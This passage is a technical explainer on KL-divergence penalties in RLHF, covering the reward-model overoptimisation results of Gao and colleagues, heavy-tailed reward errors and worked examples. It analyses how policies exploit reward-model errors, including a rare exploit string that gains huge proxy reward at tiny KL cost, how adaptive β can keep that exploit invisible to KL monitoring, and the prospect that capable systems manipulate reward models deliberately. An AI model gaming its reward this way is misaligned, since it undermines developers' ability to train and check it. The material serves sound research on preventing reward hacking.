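*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) gives the opposite advice for reasoning models and puts a token-level penalty in the loss. Zhang and Ba argue that the full gradient penalises each token for the divergence of all later tokens, which doesn't help when the reasoning is long and the reward reliable. Response length may explain part of the disagreement. The sum of later log ratios becomes noisier as responses get longer, and Shah and colleagues limited their mathematics responses to 1,024 tokens. A further drawback of the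 token-level penalty with a learned reward model is that the formula for $\pi^*$ applies only to the penalty on whole responses.

Zhang and Ba also correct the token-level estimators by multiplying them by the ratio of $\pi_\theta$ to a copy of itself that the program treats as a constant. This ratio equals 1, but its gradient is $\nabla \ln \pi_\theta$, which supplies the term otherwise missing from the loss. Another of their estimators computes the divergence exactly for the most likely tokens and samples only from the rest.

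### Adjusting β during training

A fixed β has different effects for reward models with different scales. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β to keep the KL divergence near a target, a practice it traces to Ziegler and colleagues. After each batch, their rule computes the relative error

$$e = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right)$$

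and multiplies β by $1 + 0.1e$. If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 12, β rises by 2%.

In the example, a target of 0.3 nats leads to β = 1. If the reward model's scores all doubled, the rule would lead to β = 2 and the same policy. But the target does not determine whether the 0.3 nats come from better answers or from exploiting the reward model's errors, and here the policy still gives C a probability of 12%. The rule also controls only the average divergence over prompts, so the policy can drift far from the reference model on some prompts while staying near it on others. Because the divergence adds up over tokens, longer responses use more of the target for the same change per token.

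### Moving the reference model

A reference model that follows the policy permits larger changes than a fixed one. Zhang and Ba use an exponential moving average of the policy's weights,

$$\theta_{\text{EMA}} \leftarrow \tau\, \theta_{\text{EMA}} + (1 - \tau)\, \theta,$$

where τ is slightly below 1. They credit two earlier alignment methods, TR-DPO and WARP, with the idea. Other methods reset the reference model to the current policy at intervals.

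To analyse the average, let $d = \theta - \theta_{\text{EMA}}$ be the policy's lead over it. Near the moving reference, the gradient of the KL penalty is about $\beta F d$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix. With learning rate α and reward gradient $g$, the lead changes according to

$$d_{\text{new}} = \tau d + \alpha g - \alpha \beta F d.$$

Zhang and Ba show that this process is stable if $\alpha\beta$ times the largest eigenvalue of $F$ is less than $1 + \tau$. If $g$ and $F$ change slowly, $d$ settles at a constant value, and substituting that value into the update for the policy's weights gives

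$$\Delta\theta = \frac{1-\tau}{\beta}\left(F + \frac{1-\tau}{\alpha\beta}\, I\right)^{-1} g.$$

This is a natural-gradient step with damping of $(1-\tau)/(\alpha\beta)$. Under these assumptions, which include plain gradient steps instead of Adam, a moving reference produces it from ordinary gradients without inverting any matrix. The policy keeps moving as long as the reward gradient is not zero, whereas with a fixed reference (τ = 1) the step shrinks to zero. The moving average therefore limits the policy's speed but not its total distance from the original model. Nothing then pulls the policy back towards the responses on which the learned reward model was trained.

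Zhang and Ba combined the moving reference with their new estimator and compared the result with GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose from 50.8% to 53.9%. On HotpotQA, where a 3-billion-parameter model answered questions using a search engine, the score rose from 29.7% to 45.8%. Both comparisons changed the reference and the estimator together, and both used tasks with known answers.

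### Training without the penalty

The KL penalty requires the trainer to store the reference model, which takes 14 gigabytes for 7 billion weights at two bytes each, and to run it on every response. The penalty also discourages the large changes that developers may want when they teach a model to reason at length. Shah and colleagues report that Yu and colleagues, who built the open-source training system DAPO in 2025, argue against any KL penalty because it limits exploration and uses memory. DeepSeek R1's training kept the penalty, with $k_3$ in the loss.

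Removing the penalty is less risky with a reliable checker, as the formula for $\pi^*$ shows. Suppose correct answers score 1 and wrong answers 0. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers. If the reference model is right with probability $p$, the KL divergence of this limiting policy from the reference model is $\ln(1/p)$, which is 1.4 nats for $p$ = 25% and 4.6 nats for $p$ = 1%.

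A learned reward model instead usually gives one response the highest score, and in the limit $\pi^*$ produces only that response. If the response has 300 tokens, each with a reference probability of 0.5, the divergence is 208 nats. An unpenalised policy can then drift much farther from the reference, and where it ends up depends on the reward model's most extreme score. Real networks trained with a checker may also settle on a few correct answers, so their divergence can exceed $\ln(1/p)$.

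Experiments with checkers give reasons both to drop the penalty and to keep it. In the mathematics runs by Shah and colleagues, accuracy fell as β rose, and training without a penalty worked best in a test of predicting a program's inputs or outputs. But the penalty helped when the samples came from much older versions of the policy, as often happens in large systems that generate and train at the same time. On arithmetic puzzles, with the sampler 5 to 20 updates behind the trainer, runs without a penalty became unstable. Adding either $k_1$ to the reward or $k_3$ to the loss, with β = 0.005, kept them stable. A developer with a perfect reward might therefore still want a small penalty.

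Wang and colleagues dropped the explicit KL penalty and changed the learned model's rewards instead. Their method assumes that the total error in the scores for a prompt is limited. It then seeks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy under the corrected scores. In practice, this adds a bonus to the rewards in a GRPO-style algorithm. In their experiments, the method reached a peak score of 1.43 under a gold reward model, compared with 1.27 for GRPO.

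However, the theoretical solution does not use the reference probabilities. In the three-response example, if the scores may be wrong by 4 points in total, it gives B 25% and C 75%. The KL-penalised optimum at β = 2 gives C only 3.7%, because it penalises C for being rare under the reference model. In training, Wang and colleagues' method still starts from the reference model and takes a limited number of steps, and it uses the measured KL divergence to adjust how much error to allow for.

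## How true quality changes as the proxy reward is optimised

In the example with three responses (a useless reply A, a good answer B and an overrated fabrication C), the optimal policy's expected true reward rises as β falls to about 1.9, then declines as β falls further. The reward model and its error about C stay the same throughout, so the expected true reward changes only because the policy produces each response more or less often.

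### Why the true reward turns

By the covariance identity, the expected true reward rises only while the true and proxy rewards have a positive covariance among the policy's current responses. If $t(y)$ is the true reward of a response and $\bar r$ the policy's average proxy reward, this covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(t, r) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, t(y)\, \big(r(y) - \bar r\big).$$

A drops out of the sum because its true reward is zero. The other two terms are the contributions of good answers and fabrications.

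| β | Term for B | Term for C | Covariance | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.197 | −0.054 | 0.144 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.204 | −0.123 | 0.080 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.195 | −0.183 | 0.012 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.082 | −0.518 | −0.435 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | −0.334 | −1.089 | −1.423 | −0.86 |

At the reference model, C is so rare that its growth barely lowers the true reward. At β = 1.9, the two terms cancel and the true reward peaks. By β = 0.5, the average score has risen above B's score of 1, so good answers are becoming rarer too.

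The reward model's agreement with people on samples from the reference model therefore determines only the initial slope of the curve. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) applies the identity to the probability of a set of hard cases. Weaker optimisation slows the flow of probability into that set, but without some information about which cases are hard, it cannot guarantee that the flow stops.

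Ordinary labelling noise can give a high score to a bad response that is rarely compared with others. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) considers three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. There is a 27% chance that this single comparison favours the third response. If it does, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the third response's score rises, so the best fit gives it an infinite lead over the other two. A policy that maximises the fitted score then always gives the third response, whose true reward is 0. A neural reward model shares weights across responses and usually trains for only one pass, so its errors are less extreme, but its scores for rarely compared responses are still the least certain. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao propose gradually replacing the labels with the reward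 model's own predictions, which limits the influence of a comparison that occurs only once.

### How many turning points there can be

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that, as optimisation gets stronger, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The theorem covers the KL-penalised optimum and best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the weights. If the true reward rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold. The true reward can also fall first and then rise.

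The theorem requires only that the true reward be bounded and non-negative, which does not guarantee that the expected true reward changes direction at most once as β falls. Suppose the example has a fourth response, D, with a reference probability of one in a million, a proxy reward of 6 and a true reward of 5. As β falls, the expected true reward rises to 0.32, falls to −0.84 as the policy shifts to C, and then climbs towards 5 as D replaces C. Adding 2 to every true reward would make them all non-negative without changing the shape of this curve. The expected true reward is guaranteed to change direction at most once if the true reward, as a function of the proxy reward, also does so at most once. That may be a reasonable approximation for many reward models, but it is an assumption about their errors.

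### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold reward model

Tracing such a curve with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project whose scores stood in for the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

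They then optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty. In both cases the gold reward first rose and later fell while the proxy reward kept rising, a regime known as overoptimisation. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ for the square root of the divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

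The gold reward starts at zero, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method and reward model. The fitted curves peak at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for PPO. They fall back to zero when the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-n, and 7.4 times for PPO.

The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The PPO formula is less certain because it gives an impossible infinite slope at the start of training.

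Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. For PPO, one value of $a$ fitted proxies of every size, while $b$ fell as proxy size increased, which moves the peak to a larger divergence. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than a smaller one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold rewards.

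One prompt from the best-of-n experiments illustrates behaviour that is hidden in the averages. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy reward model has 12 million parameters.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A description of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
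| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score does not follow a smooth curve for a single prompt. The gold model also wrongly scores the pothole answer above the correct one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not the gap between the labels and what people want. The two reward models may also share errors, which the experiment could not detect.

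### Noise alone does not cause the decline

In the simplest case, the proxy reward is $X + Z$, where $X$ is the true reward and $Z$ is an independent error. Multiplying each response's probability by $e^{(X+Z)/\beta}$ leaves $X$ and $Z$ independent, so the covariance between the true and proxy rewards is always the variance of $X$, which is positive. The average true reward therefore never starts to fall as optimisation strengthens, provided the averages remain finite, which heavy-tailed errors can prevent.

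Noise of this kind does waste part of the optimisation. If both parts have normal distributions, the share of any gain in proxy reward that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

When the error has a third of the variance of the true reward, three quarters of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold curves to such noise, and the later decline mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model might keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. This would also explain why $b$ falls with the size of the reward model, if larger models generalise better.

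These models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues expect that more capable systems might do so, and they warn against extrapolating their curves to such systems.

### Best-of-n compared with PPO

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gold reward, and it also overoptimised at much larger divergences. For best-of-n, the usual formula for the divergence is

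$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

so multiplying n by ten adds only about 2.3 nats once n is large. PPO starts each update from the policy that the last one produced, and without a penalty its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimisation between methods. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal and add little divergence. PPO and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher.

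In the three-response example, two policies with the same KL divergence can have very different true rewards.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | KL (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.240, 0.720, 0.039 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| KL-penalised optimum, β = 0.87 | 0.362, 0.474, 0.164 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.15 |

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, while the KL-penalised optimum also depends on their size. Under best-of-n, C's score of 3 therefore gives it no more advantage than a score of 1.1 would, and C's probability can grow at most n-fold, from 1% to just under 4% with n = 4. Best-of-n still overoptimises when n is large. Its true reward peaks at 0.71 with n = 7 and falls to −0.90 with n = 100, because C is then chosen 63% of the time. If C's true reward matched its score, the KL-penalised optimum would be the better of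 the two policies in the table.

The usual KL formula for best-of-n gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, more than the actual 0.45. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) explains that the formula can make the method's trade-off look worse than it is. For example, if a prompt has only two equally likely responses, the actual divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error is small when nearly every sampled response is different. It cannot explain why PPO used more KL divergence than best-of-n, because correcting the error would widen the difference.

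### How close each method comes to the limit

A larger KL divergence for the same reward might mean that PPO is inefficient, or that best-of-n is unusually good. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, compared both with the highest proxy reward possible at each divergence. The KL-penalised optimum $\pi^*$ attains this limit, and its log ratio to the reference model is $r(y)/\beta - \ln Z$. Averaging this equation over responses from $\pi^*$, then over responses from the reference model, and subtracting the second average from the first gives the exact gain in proxy reward:

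$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)\big].$$

At β = 2 in the example, the two divergences are 0.049 and 0.041 nats, and the gain is 0.18. The older rule, that the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence, is a special case of Monteiro Paes and colleagues' formula, already derived for normally distributed scores. They, however, present their result as disproving that rule.

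They also express the gain in any reward $r'$, including the true reward, as a covariance under the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r'] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r'] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(r',\; \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\right).$$

Developers can therefore estimate the whole curve before any training by sampling from the reference model and scoring the samples with both rewards. The estimate is unreliable if the reward model's errors occur on rare responses. For example, 100 samples have a 37% chance of containing no C, and the estimated true reward would then rise without ever falling. A sample of n responses also cannot represent a divergence above ln n, so 10,000 samples can only cover the curve up to 9.2 nats.

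In experiments on safety and on summarising Reddit posts, best-of-n came close to the limit, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. PPO's higher KL divergence is therefore at least partly due to inefficiency. Khalaf and colleagues draw n at random from a Poisson distribution, which in theory brings best-of-n even closer to the limit. If the scores are uniformly distributed, the resulting policy's KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the optimum for the same proxy reward.

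A method that gains more proxy reward per nat can also exploit the reward model's errors more efficiently. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that, for any reward model, the gap between optimising the true reward and optimising the proxy grows as the model's error increases and as β falls. Their results therefore support using better optimisers only where the reward model is accurate enough for the amount of optimisation.

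### What the KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in one set of PPO runs, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward, but their gold reward was no higher. The penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, so it affected quality much like stopping the run early.

The equivalence of penalties and early stopping under an exact natural gradient predicts only part of this result, because it also implies equal proxy rewards at a given divergence, and in the experiment the proxy rewards differed. The penalty must therefore have led to different policies, which scored higher under the proxy but not under the gold model. The three-response example suggests one way this can happen. At equal divergence, the KL-penalised optimum had a higher proxy reward than an ordinary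 gradient step because of C. If a penalty gives training time to approach that optimum, it may help the policy find the reward model's errors as well as better answers.

This result is weaker evidence against the penalty than it may appear. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. It also covers only the best gold reward at each divergence, so it doesn't reflect the penalty's benefit in runs that continue too long.

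PPO's limit on each update also slows the policy's drift from the initial model. Gao and colleagues write that this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and that they do not know why. Ratio clipping may contribute by slowing the rise in probability of rare, overrated responses, but their experiments did not vary the clip range.

### How much optimisation a set of comparisons supports

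More preference data should make a reward model safe to optimise further. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, and that more data improved the gold reward after that, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

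$$\sqrt{\min\{K, \ln M\}}.$$

This result comes from a simplified model in which the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The reference policy is independent of the rewards, and the optimised policy depends on them only through the comparisons. The optimised policy's gain then has two upper limits.

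- A policy within $K$ nats of the reference can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, because selecting high rewards from a normal distribution more strictly costs KL divergence.
- $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data reveal nothing about any other response, so the gain cannot exceed what the best of the compared responses offers, which is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1 + 2pM)}$.

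Optimisation beyond about $\ln(pM)$ nats is therefore useless in this model, because the comparisons contain no further information to exploit. According to the upper limit, each doubling of the data adds ln 2 = 0.69 nats to the useful budget, but the actual increase could be smaller. The best strategy that Aouad and colleagues construct compares every pair within a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, and its useful budget grows by half as much, 0.35 nats per doubling. Returns diminish quickly in either case. If every response is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the upper limit on the gain by only 37%.

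To test the formula, the team used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies based on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site. The team then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and applied best-of-n with every proxy. They recorded the peak gold reward for each of ten dataset sizes and fitted four formulas to the peaks. The table gives the share of variance that each formula explained for the smallest proxy under best-of-n.

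| Gain grows with | Labels without noise | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| $\ln M$ | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| $M$ | 0.571 | 0.537 |

For the larger proxies, the square root of the logarithm explained between 97% and 99% of the variance with noiseless labels, and it fitted significantly better than the logarithm. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking, it explained about 95% to 96%. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The evidence for the square root of the logarithm over the plain logarithm is less clear, since both fit about equally well for the smallest proxy.

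These fits relate the peak gain to the amount of data. They do not test whether the KL divergence at the peak grows by 0.69 nats each time the data doubles, which is the part of the theory a developer would use to decide how far to optimise. The datasets also grew by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts.

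Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and policy tilting, which reweights the sampled responses according to the formula for the KL-penalised optimum. They leave policy training to future work. Since PPO uses much more KL divergence for the same gain, a KL limit that suits best-of-n would probably stop a PPO run far too early.

### Retraining the reward model during optimisation

Iterated RLHF alternates between optimising the policy and retraining the reward model, as Ziegler and colleagues did, on new comparisons of the current policy's responses. In the example, C makes up only 1% of the reference model's responses but 12% of the policy's at β = 1, so labellers would soon find it.

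Gao and colleagues used their PPO curve to predict the benefit. Suppose $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, the distances add up, and each new reward model is as good near the current policy as the first was near the initial one. Adding the gains from the rounds gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b \ln \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b \ln d) + b\,d \ln k.$$

Retraining thus adds $b\,d \ln k$ to the final gold reward. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so the formula must fail at some point, as they acknowledge. The formula also predicts that retraining doesn't change the losses captured by $a$, such as those from random noise.

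Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of PPO on a 410-million-parameter policy, using proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters and a gold reward model with 7 billion. Each round added preferences on 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and ended below its starting level. When each round restarted from the supervised model, the gold reward stayed positive by the fourth round, even at high divergences. The gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every variant.

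The way the rounds build on each other made a large difference.

| Choice | Best result | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Train each reward model on all the data so far | Using only the newest data, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, gave lower gold rewards, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Starting policy | Restart from the supervised model | Continuing from the last policy failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation; averaging its weights with its starting point recovered partly |
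| Reward models | The newest one alone was about as good as any combination of small models | Averaging scores or weights across rounds brought little; taking the lowest score helped more with the larger proxy |

When training continued from an overoptimised policy, the average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which leaves PPO few differences between responses to learn from.

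This outcome does not refute the prediction, which assumes that training continues from the last policy. The prediction is for a given distance divided into short rounds, whereas Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 PPO steps in every round, long enough for the policy to overoptimise before the reward model changed. Their experiment suggests that the reward model should be retrained before the gold reward falls, but they did not compare rounds of different lengths. Restarting from the supervised model avoids the problem but discards the policy's progress in each round.

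### Ensembles of reward models

When new comparisons are too expensive, developers can train several reward models on the same data and treat disagreement among them as a warning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five that differed only in their random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose all five models agree on A's score and give B a score of 1, but give C scores of 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1. C's average is then 1, the same as B's score. Subtracting half the variance lowers C's score to 0, and taking the lowest score lowers it to −1.

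The experiments used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold reward model with 7 billion, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, using the lowest score or the variance penalty led to no overoptimisation, but using the plain average still did when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the first two rules reduced overoptimisation but removed it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). With a single reward model, removing it required β = 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

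Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that optimising the average of several reward models gives a result closer to that of optimising the true reward as more models are added. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. This result requires the models' errors to cancel on average, but models trained on the same comparisons can all make the same mistake. If all five gave C a score of 3, none of the three rules would lower that score.

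## When a small KL divergence does not prevent reward hacking

KL divergence averages log ratios over the policy's responses, so it can stay small while a few responses become vastly more likely.

Suppose the reference model would produce a certain worthless string with a probability of one in a trillion, and the reward model gives that string a score of 100,000. A new policy gives this exploit a probability of 0.001 and scales down all other responses slightly to make room. Its KL divergence from the reference model is

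$$0.001 \ln \frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} + 0.999 \ln 0.999 = 0.0207 - 0.0010 = 0.0197 \text{ nats}.$$

The exploit has become a billion times more likely, but the logarithm of that factor is only 20.7, and the KL divergence averages it over the policy's responses, of which only one in a thousand is the exploit. The expected proxy reward rises by 100. If the exploit has a true reward of 0 and the other responses are the useless reply A, the good answer B and the overrated fabrication C, the expected true reward falls by 0.0003.

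The exploit also leaves little KL divergence for real improvement. Without the exploit, the optimal policy for β = 3 used about 0.02 nats to raise the expected true reward by 0.04. With it, the optimal policy at the same KL divergence uses almost all of it to produce the exploit. This policy corresponds to a β of about 4,800, at which B's one-point lead over A raises B's odds relative to A by only 0.02%.

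Whether monitoring the KL divergence would reveal the exploit depends on how the developer applies the penalty. With β fixed at 1, the optimal policy produces almost nothing but the exploit, and its divergence is a conspicuous 27.6 nats. If the developer instead adjusts β to hold the divergence near a small target, the divergence looks normal while the policy exploits the reward model.

### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

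*Catastrophic Goodhart* generalises this example. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that a response from the reference model scores above $t$. The distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if $\bar F(t)$ eventually falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-ct}$, however small the positive constant $c$. Now raise the total probability of scores above $t$ to $1/t$. The expected score rises by roughly 1 or more, because responses scoring at least $t$ now appear once in every $t$ samples. The cost is about

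$$\frac{1}{t} \ln \frac{1/t}{\bar F(t)} \text{ nats}.$$

The table shows the divergence for three kinds of tail.

| Threshold $t$ | Heavy tail, $\bar F = 1/t^3$ | Exponential tail, $\bar F = e^{-t}$ | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.00 | 500,000 |

Under the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for the same gain shrinks towards zero. Using $c/t$ instead of $1/t$ gives a gain of about $c$, so for any chosen expected reward and KL divergence, some policy exceeds that reward while staying below that divergence. The theorem for language models requires only that the score depend on the finished text and have a finite mean under the reference model. If the true reward is light-tailed, a second theorem shows that its average can change only slightly when the divergence is tiny. The proxy reward can then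 grow without limit while the true reward ends up no better than the reference model's.

The favourable result for light-tailed errors needs the stronger assumption that the error $X$ is independent of the true reward $V$. If $V$ also has no upper limit, the expected true reward of the KL-penalised optimum grows without limit as β approaches zero. An independent error does not change the selection for true reward, provided that the averages of $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$ are finite for every β. Normal distributions meet this condition, but exponential ones do not.

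Whether the error is independent of the true reward $V$ matters even when the error averages zero at every value of $V$. In one counterexample, $V$ has a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors. If we keep only responses above an ever higher score, *Catastrophic Goodhart* says the average true reward approaches 0, while a direct calculation gives 1. In either case, stricter selection stops improving quality. This selection also fails for independent errors if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true reward, so the problem is not specific to KL divergence.

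### What measurements of reward models can show

*Catastrophic Goodhart* also tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random sequences were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

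Sampling is unlikely to find very rare responses. If an exploit has a probability of one in a trillion, a sample of 16,000 responses has about a one in 60 million chance of containing it. The team therefore also searched for high-scoring sequences with an algorithm designed to attack language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in expected score.

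These results make catastrophic failure seem less likely for these two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. The tests also measured scores rather than errors. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not show that the errors are independent of quality. The overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured suggests that the errors do depend on quality, since light-tailed, independent errors should not have made the true reward fall.

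A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the score. With a cap of 10, the exploit adds only about 0.01 to the expected proxy reward in the example. The cap has little effect on ordinary comparisons, because under the Bradley-Terry model a lead of 10 implies a 99.995% probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred. A cap would be harmful where real value is heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to take huge gains and losses into account.

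### Whether training would find the exploit

The theorems show that bad policies with a small KL divergence exist, but not that training reaches them. Policy-gradient training uses only responses that the policy samples. A run that samples 2 million responses has a one-in-500,000 chance of including the exploit, and until the policy samples it, the exploit's score of 100,000 has no direct effect on the weights. *Catastrophic Goodhart* acknowledges that the outcome depends on training dynamics.

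This protection fails if partial versions of the exploit also score well. Suppose the exploit is a response with twelve particular flourishes, and the reference model includes each of them independently one time in ten. All twelve appear together once in a trillion responses. But each flourish appears in a tenth of the samples, so if it raises the score on its own, the policy gradient reinforces it. If every flourish becomes 1.2 times as likely with each batch, its probability reaches 62% after ten batches, and about three responses in a thousand contain all twelve.

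This gradual route produces a KL divergence of 9.6 nats, far more than a direct jump to a similar probability does. A strict KL limit would stop it, but many real runs reach higher divergences. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, PPO reached its best gold reward at 27 nats. If only the complete set of flourishes raised the score, training would get no signal from partial versions and would probably never produce the complete set.

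Because responses share weights, reinforcing a common response that scores well can also make a similar exploit more likely. A single sample of the exploit may be enough for the policy to learn it if the algorithm does not normalise advantages. With RLOO, the exploit's advantage would be about 100,000, and its gradient would dominate the batch. GRPO would give it an advantage of at most 2.47 in a group of eight.

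### The chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1.$$

The policy that gives the exploit a probability of 0.001 makes it a billion times more likely than the reference model does, so the chi-squared divergence is about one million. For a single sample of the exploit at β = 1, a KL penalty subtracts 20.7 from its score of 100,000, whereas a penalty of half the chi-squared divergence has the same effect on the gradient as subtracting a billion.

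Under this penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by

$$1 + \frac{r(y) - \bar r_{\text{ref}}}{\beta},$$

as long as none of these factors is negative, where $\bar r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's average score. Probability therefore grows linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. At β = 1, the exploit's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in ten million.

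The change also helps in the ordinary three-response example. With β = 1, the chi-squared optimum has a KL divergence of 0.117 nats, and the KL-penalised optimum reaches the same divergence at β = 1.41.

| Penalty | Probability of C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the chi-squared divergence, β = 1 | 3.7% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| KL, β = 1.41 | 6.1% | 0.61 | 0.31 |

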